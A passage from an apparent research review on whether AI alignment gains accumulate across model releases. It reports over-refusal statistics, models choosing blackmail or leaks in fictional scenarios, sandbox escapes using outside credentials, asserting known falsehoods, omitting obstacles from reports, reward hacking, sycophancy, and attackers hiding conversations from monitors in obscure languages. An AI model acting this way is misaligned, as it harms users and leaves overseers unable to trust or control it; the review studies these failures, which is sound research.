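| OR-Bench | Qwen 1.5 7B → Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.85% → 0.80% | 4.3% → 0.2% | 4.1 → 5.4 |
| SSP-Bench | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 3.9% → 7.2% | 32.0% → 3.1% | 2.2 → 3.3 |
| SSP-Bench | Claude 3.5 → Claude 4.5 | 32.2% → 3.2% | 0.7% → 6.8% | 2.9 → 3.3 |

The step from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 looks almost entirely like a change in the refusal threshold. False refusals nearly disappeared, but harmful compliance rose about ninefold, even though the newer model is much larger. The step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 was probably a real improvement, since false refusals fell by two thirds while harmful compliance rose by about one answer.

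Qwen comes closest to improving on both errors. Between versions 1.5 and 2.5, harmful compliance almost vanished and false refusals stayed about the same. Qwen 2 cut harmful compliance to 0.3%, but its false refusals rose to 2.9%. Qwen 2.5 then brought false refusals back down without losing the gain in safety, so improvements accumulated on both measures, at least on this test.

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though it refused nearly twice as many of the harmless ones. A test of false refusals alone would therefore show a decline. Claude came to answer more prompts of both kinds, and its ability to tell them apart improved less.

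The Claude result is also less secure. Deniz and colleagues report lower safety rates for some of the same models in a comparison of two AI judges. With those figures, GPT's d′ rises from 1.6 to 3.3, but Claude's rises only from 3.0 to 3.1. Harmful compliance is hard to score. The two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit agreed closely on false refusals, but one put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers and answers that gave only indirect help.

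*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows more clearly what a small change can do. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety examples gave a stock apology and refusal, then explained the danger. In another, they contained only the explanation.

Dropping the stock sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Even with the less favourable test, d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.1. The stock sentence had apparently taught the model to associate refusing with alarming words. The gain also seems to add to those from existing methods that reduce false refusals while a model is running. When Kim and Kim applied these methods, the models trained on explanations alone still had the lowest false refusal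 rates.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic publishes both error rates in the system cards that accompany its models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. *Section 8*, a summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 99.27% and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from different tests, because Anthropic had added a category of requests about illegal drugs and rearranged some others, so the apparent tripling of both error rates in one generation may not reflect a change in the models.

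Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 did take the same test. False refusals fell from 0.71% with Opus 4.6 to 0.06% with Mythos Preview, while harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to 2.2%. By the formula, d′ improved slightly, from 4.9 to 5.3. But nearly all of the extra harmful compliance came from the drugs category, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Averaging over all categories makes this specific weakness look like a slight increase in permissiveness overall.

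Later system cards show more of these one-sided changes. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

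These rates also leave out the separate classifiers that screen conversations. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 itself, but evaluators using *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that science questions were flagged as biology or cybersecurity and passed to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

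According to Anthropic's card, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but the company deliberately kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. This is a reasonable use of the threshold, because when a harmful answer can do more damage, preventing one justifies more false refusals, even if the classifier hasn't improved.

### Answering part of the question

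A refusal threshold can't separate harmful from harmless intent in some requests. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. A person planning a celebration and a person building a bomb could type exactly the same words, and no model could tell the two people apart from the words alone.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to judge intent also made it inconsistent. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutral question about igniting fireworks remotely with full technical details, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

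For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore trained the model to judge what its answer would make possible. The model can answer in full, give general information without usable instructions, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative. During training, one automatic grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h. The reward is

r = h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A useful overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

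Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with this method and one with refusal training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose for all three kinds of request.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so more informative refusals could account for much of this gain. The gains on harmless and ambiguous requests, which matter more for false refusals, were small.

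OpenAI had also changed its policy to allow general overviews of some subjects that its models used to refuse, which makes it easier for a partial answer to count as safe. But human reviewers who didn't see the policy reached a similar verdict. They judged 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training, and found them more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

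GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and its mistakes were less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, the share that posed a moderate or high risk fell from 43% to 15%. This comparison is the best evidence that a leading developer improved both safety and helpfulness on the same prompts, although it measured helpfulness rather than the rate of false refusals. Other differences between the two models may also have contributed to the gains.

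Partial answers make the older benchmarks harder to interpret. Kim and Kim count a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as a failure, while a more lenient grader might accept it as an answer. If a developer trains its next model to give cautious overviews, that model's false refusal rate could rise or fall depending on which rule the benchmark uses.

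## Are these gains more than a by-product of capability?

Some of these gains are only by-products of capability. More capable models know more, so they answer more questions correctly on a truthfulness test even if nobody has worked on truthfulness. Such a score can rise every year while alignment research makes no cumulative progress, and that gives no reason to expect progress on failures that extra knowledge doesn't fix. But other gains, including those from the best jailbreak defences, are much larger than differences in capability can explain.

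### Ranking models by ability and by safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks simply rank models by general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They started with a table of 26 chat models and their results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exams. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then calculated the table's first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the 12 results that separates the models most widely:

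capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here b is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark, and w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.

They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that higher meant safer. Spearman's formula measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

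Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8. Ren and colleagues call ρ a benchmark's capabilities correlation and count anything below 0.40 as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation |
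|---|---|---|
| Brier score on MMLU, a broad exam | Accurate, well-calibrated answers | 0.96 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 0.79 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
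| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The two calibration figures are correlations with exam accuracy, not with the capability score. Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error for comparing models, because higher accuracy alone can improve a Brier score.

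That advice depends on the questions, because a low correlation on one set doesn't guarantee a low one on another. On Humanity's Last Exam, rising accuracy can lower calibration error too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on that exam among the six tests in the organisation's index of model risks.

### Reading a correlation

A high correlation means that more capable models usually do better on the test, but it doesn't explain why. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more alignment work, so some of the correlation may reflect that work.

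Rankings also don't reflect any gain that all models share. If every developer adopted a method that added ten points to each model's TruthfulQA score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation would still be 0.81. There is a hint of such an effect in the study. TruthfulQA scores rose more steeply with capability among chat models (a slope of 38) than among base models (a slope of 31), which have had only their initial training on text.

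A low correlation means that general ability doesn't determine the ranking, but as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse. For WMDP this is true almost by definition, because models score higher by knowing less about a subject that capable models know well. On jailbreak tests, weaker models may do better partly because they can't follow a complicated attack or write a convincing answer to it.

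The jailbreak correlations are also too weak to support much of a conclusion. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.39 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and only one of the three is that strong. The results count against the hope that capability makes models safe, but they don't show that it makes them easier to jailbreak.

### Does capability protect against attacks?

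The answer depends on the kind of attack. Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 between capability and scores on older robustness tests, which use typos, paraphrases and deliberately confusing sentences. A model that reads better handles these better. The jailbreaks were different, and came from three sources: 1,405 templates written by people, a set written by another model, and strings of text that an automated search had found would make models comply.

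AISI reached a similar conclusion with human attackers. It used data from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so a straight line based on exam scores accounts for slightly less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

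Davies describes the trend as positive but small compared with the jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours in AISI's jailbreak tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, gives the example of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger and does better on capability benchmarks, but its resistance was not proportionally higher.

AISI infers that safeguards depend mostly on the effort companies put into them. The low R² isn't enough to show this, because anything other than exam performance could explain the remaining 90% of the variation, including which attacks people happened to try. The thirtyfold gap in jailbreak time between biological and other requests to a single model is better evidence, because the model's general ability was the same for both.

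A model's capability can even help an attacker. AISI points out that a capable model may understand an obscure language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. The attacker can then hold a harmful conversation that the monitor can't read.

Capability can't explain some of the gains in truthfulness and refusals either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed far less than its predecessor, though its knowledge was about the same. OpenAI's replacement for refusal training made otherwise matched models answer ambiguous requests more safely. But GPT-5.5's improvement on GPT-5 came mainly from greater knowledge.

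### The correlations on newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and later studies have found weaker or less consistent relationships between safety and capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They started with models from 2024 and 2025, then added about the same number in July 2026.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, original models | After adding more models |
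|---|---|---|
| Completing multi-step retail tasks | 0.60 | not retested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting three published jailbreak templates | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Both safety correlations moved in the direction we would expect if developers had learned to make more capable models safer, but the uncertainty range for each change includes zero. Wang and colleagues' own work gives good reason for caution, because an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks disappeared when they included more models. The correlation was −0.64 among their first seven models and 0.02 among 18.

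The developer seems to matter a great deal. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to be safer on both measures, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. For Google, Meta and Mistral, both correlations were negative. These figures are rough because each company contributed only four to eight models. Still, models with similar exam results behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini chose blackmail or a leak in 1% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-V3 did in about 81%.

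*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its LMArena rating, which is based on people's preferences between chatbots. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), more capable agents coped slightly better when testers disturbed their interactions, but the sample was only ten models, so the trend could be due to chance. Two DeepSeek models whose capability scores differed by one point differed more than tenfold in how much their performance fell on one benchmark.

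It is harder to tell whether honesty under pressure improves with capability. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* found that training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A later blog post, *smarter models lie less*, used the models on MASK's public leaderboard and found that honesty correlated positively with capability scores. The correlation was 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.47 with LiveBench, a broad capability test. It was only 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, which could be chance.

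The two analyses used different models and different measures of capability. MASK's scoring also favours weak models, because it gives full credit for evasive answers and for having no consistent belief to contradict. A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*'s announcement recalculated the correlation between accuracy and honesty without those cases, and it weakened from −0.72 to −0.57. The benchmark's creators were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it falls. The leaderboard results now make it doubtful even that honesty fails to improve, although the blog post warns that a sufficiently smart model might recognise a fictional scenario and pretend to be honest.

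### Does sycophancy still worsen with capability?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was the clearest early case of an alignment failure that grew with capability. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces this finding to Perez and colleagues, who showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The correlation of −0.67 in *Safetywashing* comes from the same kind of test.

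On factual questions, the trend has largely reversed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 questions, first alone and then with a user's suggested answer. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. But wrong suggestions lowered every model's accuracy, and larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes. Presenting the wrong answer as something "we think" did the most damage, cutting average accuracy by 29 percentage points.

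The improvement may itself be a by-product of capability, since a model that has learned a fact well is less likely to abandon it under pressure. It also isn't universal. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models were clearly less sycophantic on medical questions, but the trend was less clear among Llama 3 models. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted a misleading hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5 accepted none. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24–32% of the time. The paper suggests that a model needs some skill to invent a justification for a wrong answer to a hard problem.

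Flattery can't be checked against correct answers, and there is less sign of progress on it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) gave three generations of Gemini models the same 350 prompts, many of which asked for praise or approval. On a sycophancy scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.94 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42. Capability rose over this period, but sycophancy ended about where it began. The evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also the main judge, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores were Keough, three family members and an acquaintance.

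*FIGS* (2026) found that eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic in long conversations. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then made significantly more errors in the opposite direction, such as responding coldly to someone who needed support.

This resembles a change in a model's refusal threshold. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found the same pattern in how models respond to evidence. Models that deferred less to users were also less willing to revise their answers when given good reason to. A lower sycophancy score may therefore mean that a model has become more stubborn. It would count as a gain in judgement only if the model remained as willing to accept correct suggestions.

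### Is a free gain still a gain?

One could reply to Ren and colleagues that the source of an improvement doesn't matter, because users benefit from a correct answer whether it came from alignment research or a larger training run. Gains that come with capability may even be more dependable, because capability keeps rising.

Ren and colleagues accept part of this. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and closely follows capability, they expect larger models to improve on it without special effort. They conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain or get worse.

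The reply is much weaker for those problems. More capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon. AISI also found that larger models are better at changing people's political views, and that some techniques for making models more persuasive also make their claims less accurate. These changes are by-products of capability too. Suppose a new model complies with half as many harmful requests as the old one, but each harmful answer is three times as useful to an attacker. The expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the safety score has improved.

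Some safety gains that seem to come from capability alone may be the result of earlier alignment research. Ren and colleagues suggest judging a new safety technique partly by how much it makes safety improve with scale. For example, a method that taught models to use all their reasoning ability to spot harmful requests might work better on each new model without further research. That would come close to compounding, but it would also produce a high capabilities correlation, which Ren and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

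Researchers could separate the effects of capability and alignment research by training models of several sizes with and without an alignment technique, then comparing their safety scores. If both sets of models improved equally with size, capability would explain the improvement. If the technique's advantage grew with size, alignment research would account for part of the later gains.

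## Do alignment gains last from one model to the next?

Some alignment gains last. Developers can reuse data, classifiers and tests for a new model, and at least one serious failure has become much rarer across recent releases. But later training easily undoes the good behaviour in a model's weights, and several new models have done better than their predecessors on some alignment tests and worse on others.

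Losing part of the gain at each release severely limits progress. Suppose a team halves a failure rate while developing each model, starting from 20%. If every gain carries over, the fourth model fails 1.25% of the time. If none does, all four fail 10% of the time. If each model keeps half of its predecessor's halvings and adds one, the total never exceeds two, because a model with two would pass on one and the next model would add one back. The failure rate therefore levels off at 5%. In general, keeping a share k of the gains allows at most 1/(1 − k) halvings, so a team that keeps 90% could approach ten, or a failure rate of about 0.02%.

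### Where developers keep a gain

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer that trains a new model from scratch starts with random weights, so nothing carries over directly from the old model. If the developer continues training the old model instead, the new one keeps whatever the further training doesn't overwrite. Companies rarely say which they did for a given release.

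Capability gains face the same problem. The transformer outlasted every early model that used it because it is a design, which developers can build into any new model. Alignment has reusable methods and materials too, such as collections of example refusals, or the formula OpenAI used to reward GPT-5 for answers that were both safe and helpful. Developers can reuse these, but have to check that they still work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of model training and earlier ones. The summary is brief, but the similarity suggests that Anthropic reuses much of its training process from one model to the next.

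Some gains stay outside the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic can improve the classifiers used in these safeguards separately and put them in front of its next model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

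Fable 5.1 had already produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5, so if Anthropic is right about robustness, the gains seem to have accumulated over two releases.

The quickest way to repair a model's behavior is to change the system prompt, the instructions a company adds before each conversation. Anthropic addressed most of a group of weaknesses in Mythos 5, including some in child safety, by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and put off repairs in training until future models. A company can copy such instructions to its next model in minutes, but they don't help customers who run the model with their own prompt.

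### A mixed record across releases

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to a successor of each. Professional testers had written the prompts to elicit help with crime, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and half included an image. People rated the responses, and a prompt counted as a successful attack if it produced any harmful content.

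| Models | All attacks | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude 3.5 → Claude 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

Claude became easier to attack with both text and image prompts. GPT-5 was slightly harder to attack with text than GPT-4o, but much easier to attack with images. The paper also gives a second set of figures for the older models that conflicts with the first, and using it would make the increases in vulnerability for GPT and Claude even larger.

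Reduced caution is a more likely cause of the newer GPT and Claude models' higher rates than a change in raters, since these models declined far fewer of the prompts outright. The second round used a different panel, which may have been stricter, but stricter raters should have pushed up the rates for all four families, and those for Pixtral and Qwen fell. The result doesn't hold for every kind of harmful request. On SSP-Bench, which uses direct requests, GPT-5 complied about a tenth as often as GPT-4o.

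*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that robustness rose from one Anthropic model to another and then fell at the next release.

Anthropic's overall assessments of its own models have changed little. It described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users do harm, as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. About a month later, it reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. It rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. This doesn't necessarily mean Sonnet 5's tendencies were worse, because the risk also depends on capability.

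Individual behaviours have changed much more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

The largest improvement was in a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Opus 5.5, from a different line of models, was 3.3%. The similarly low rates in both lines suggest a method that works on more than one model, although earlier Opus models may never have had the problem to the same degree. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in real use could be worse.

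OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports similarly mixed results. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This decline is probably real because both tests concern the same behaviour, although a company that runs dozens of tests on each release should expect a few results to get worse by chance. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduce the omissions, which is another repair outside the weights.

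### Harmless training can undo refusals

Companies often train a finished model further, for example on their own documents. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes early experiments on Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps.

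Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether more safety training would make refusals last. They trained some copies of two open models on either 256 or about 10,000 extra examples of refusals, then trained every copy on 100 ordinary questions and answers.

| Model | Extra refusals | Harmful answers, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
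| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6% → 75% | 69% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% → 86% | 66% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% → 60% | 63% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 7% → 64% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0% → 72% | 74% → 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% → 68% | 74% → 69% |

The extra refusals removed every harmful answer at first, but little of that gain lasted. For Qwen, the copies with extra safety training ended up slightly worse than the copy without it.

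Guo and colleagues emphasise that knowledge survived much better than refusals, but this is only partly true for Llama. The ordinary copy lost about a third of its MMLU margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The contrast is clearer with a gentler training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. After training on 5,000 harmless examples this way, Llama's MMLU score fell only from 69% to 65%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 45%.

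Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after the short training, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Making one damaged model start its answers with an apology cut its rate of harmful answers from 86% to 35%.

This suggests that the model still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. Guo and colleagues supported this by copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of its original leaning towards refusal. They tested the model's knowledge after the repair, but those tests wouldn't show whether it had also begun to refuse harmless requests. Still, a small set of good examples seems to be a more durable asset for a developer than the refusals it produces.

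Some later training does broader damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. Training on risky financial advice can be enough to cause it.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which behavioural traits passed to a model through seemingly unrelated training data. If a developer trains a new model on text from an old one, both good and bad tendencies might carry over this way. But in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) left this effect out of their experiments because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets.

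### The same model under different instructions

A model's resistance to jailbreaks can change even if its weights don't. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven older open models with three kinds of attack. They prepared each attack against a model's default set-up, then reran it unchanged with system prompts that gave the model different personalities. The success rate of one attack against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of another against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%.

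In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one of five personalities made the model easier to break than the default did. We would expect about that many even if the default were no safer or weaker than the other five set-ups, because at least one of them would then do worse about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 pairings. The size of the swings matters more than this count. No personality was reliably dangerous. A prompt that made Llama 2 7B conscientious raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points, another's by 4 and the third's not at all.

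Newer models may be steadier, and none of the seven answered plain harmful requests under any of these prompts. But the swings are larger than most of the differences between releases in Ford and colleagues' study, so a comparison under one system prompt may not hold under another. Changing the system prompt to fix one behaviour could also make some attack more effective, and the developer would notice only by rerunning its jailbreak tests.

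### Repairs that interfere

Africa and Mani, who work at AISI, found that consistency training, a popular method, reduces some alignment failures and strengthens another. Consistency training teaches a model to give matching answers when a question comes in different forms, or when it answers the same question several times. It saves labor because nobody has to supply correct answers. Africa and Mani planted a single fault in each of many copies of open models, then trained each copy with one of seven consistency methods.

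Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. One method trains a model's internal activity to stay the same whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. On average, it cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

This is probably because consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. If a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, a sycophantic model agrees and adds praise in much the same way every time. The reward hacks varied far more from one answer to the next, so consistency training disrupted them.

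Each copy had only one planted fault, so these results don't show what would happen to a model with several. As a side effect, the same models became more compliant with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, and the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may simply be because they had received more training, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

The order of the repairs matters too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in Llama models with only their initial training on text, but had almost no net effect in versions already trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy first, because consistency training then no longer undoes that reduction.

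*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) gives a general account of such interactions, based on methods for improving AI agents' performance on tasks. Two repairs can fix the same failure, fix different failures, or clash. They can clash because the first may commit the system to a bad plan that the second then helps it carry out. On one set of tasks, better support for carrying out plans raised a small model's score from 34 to 89, but when the model also had an unsuitable learned skill, it scored about 2 with or without the support. Similarly, consistency training makes a sycophantic model more consistently sycophantic.

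### Which gains carry over?

Tests, data and classifiers carry over best, because developers can reuse and improve them whatever happens to a particular model. Developers have to restore refusals after many kinds of further training, but this takes little effort. Honesty under pressure and openness about obstacles both declined in recent releases, so developers have to make those gains again.

Capability research is better protected against such losses, because a company would hesitate to release a new coding model that was worse at coding. Companies do release models that score worse than their predecessors on an alignment test if they judge the overall risk acceptable, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. This can be sensible for a single model, but gains on that test then stop accumulating.

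There is less evidence that gains stack than that they accumulate. The most promising combinations keep the two gains in separate components, such as a model trained to refuse and a classifier in front of it, so that changing one doesn't alter the other. Both may still catch the same cases, as OpenAI's two cybersecurity checks mostly did. Repairs to the same weights are harder to combine, because the result can depend on their order and on the model's existing faults.

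Comparing successive models can't establish whether alignment gains last, because developers change many things between releases. Researchers could test this directly by adding fixes to a single model one at a time and rerunning every alignment test after each, or by training a model against many failures at once, as AI agents did with ten failures in 2026.

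## Which parts of alignment still depend on expert judgment?

Experts still have to judge much of the research on overseeing AI systems that outperform people, finding out what a model knows or wants, and planning for systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can write an answer key for the cases that matter most. Researchers who audit models for hidden goals have tried to create cases with known answers by planting the goals themselves, and their tools now score better on such tests than in 2025. But tools that had helped with planted goals gave no measurable help when researchers tried them on models' ordinary behaviour.

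### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest research to evaluate is in what he calls "number go up" domains, where people agree on a number to raise or lower, such as a language model's loss. Some alignment research is like this, such as work to reduce how often a model cheats on a task or flatters its users.

Carlsmith's next category is normal science, such as biology and physics. Scientists have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next, and they can't settle those questions with a single number. But new experiments and mathematical proofs eventually resolve many of their disagreements, so Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating this kind of work. He puts most experimental alignment research here. He also thinks capability researchers rely on the same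 kind of judgment when they choose and interpret experiments, so the contrast between the two fields isn't absolute.

In conceptual research, people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements can last for centuries. His definition depends on what evidence is available, not on how abstract the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

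Questions that depend on expert judgment can become testable. People could once only argue about whether a model might behave well during training to protect goals that differ from the ones training is meant to instill. As models became more capable, researchers could start to test parts of that idea.

### Where the answer key is missing

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones, and another has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Weak-to-strong generalisation, a related problem in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, has a standard score.

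But the methods are meant for questions that nobody can answer yet. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the work into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. Physicists could at least check the crowdworkers' verdicts. If an AI system produced string theory beyond any physicist's ability, though, physicists might be no better at evaluating it than the crowdworkers, and nobody could check either group's verdicts. Experts can usually check a flaw that an AI assistant points out, but if it reports no flaws, they can't easily tell whether it missed one.

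Getting a model to reveal its latent knowledge is hard to score for a similar reason. Researchers can train a model to keep a secret word and then test which methods recover it, but they can check the result only because they chose the word. If they want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, they have no independent record of its suspicions to compare with the answer.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that scores explanations by reconstruction instead. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The score is higher when the reconstruction is closer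 to the original activation.

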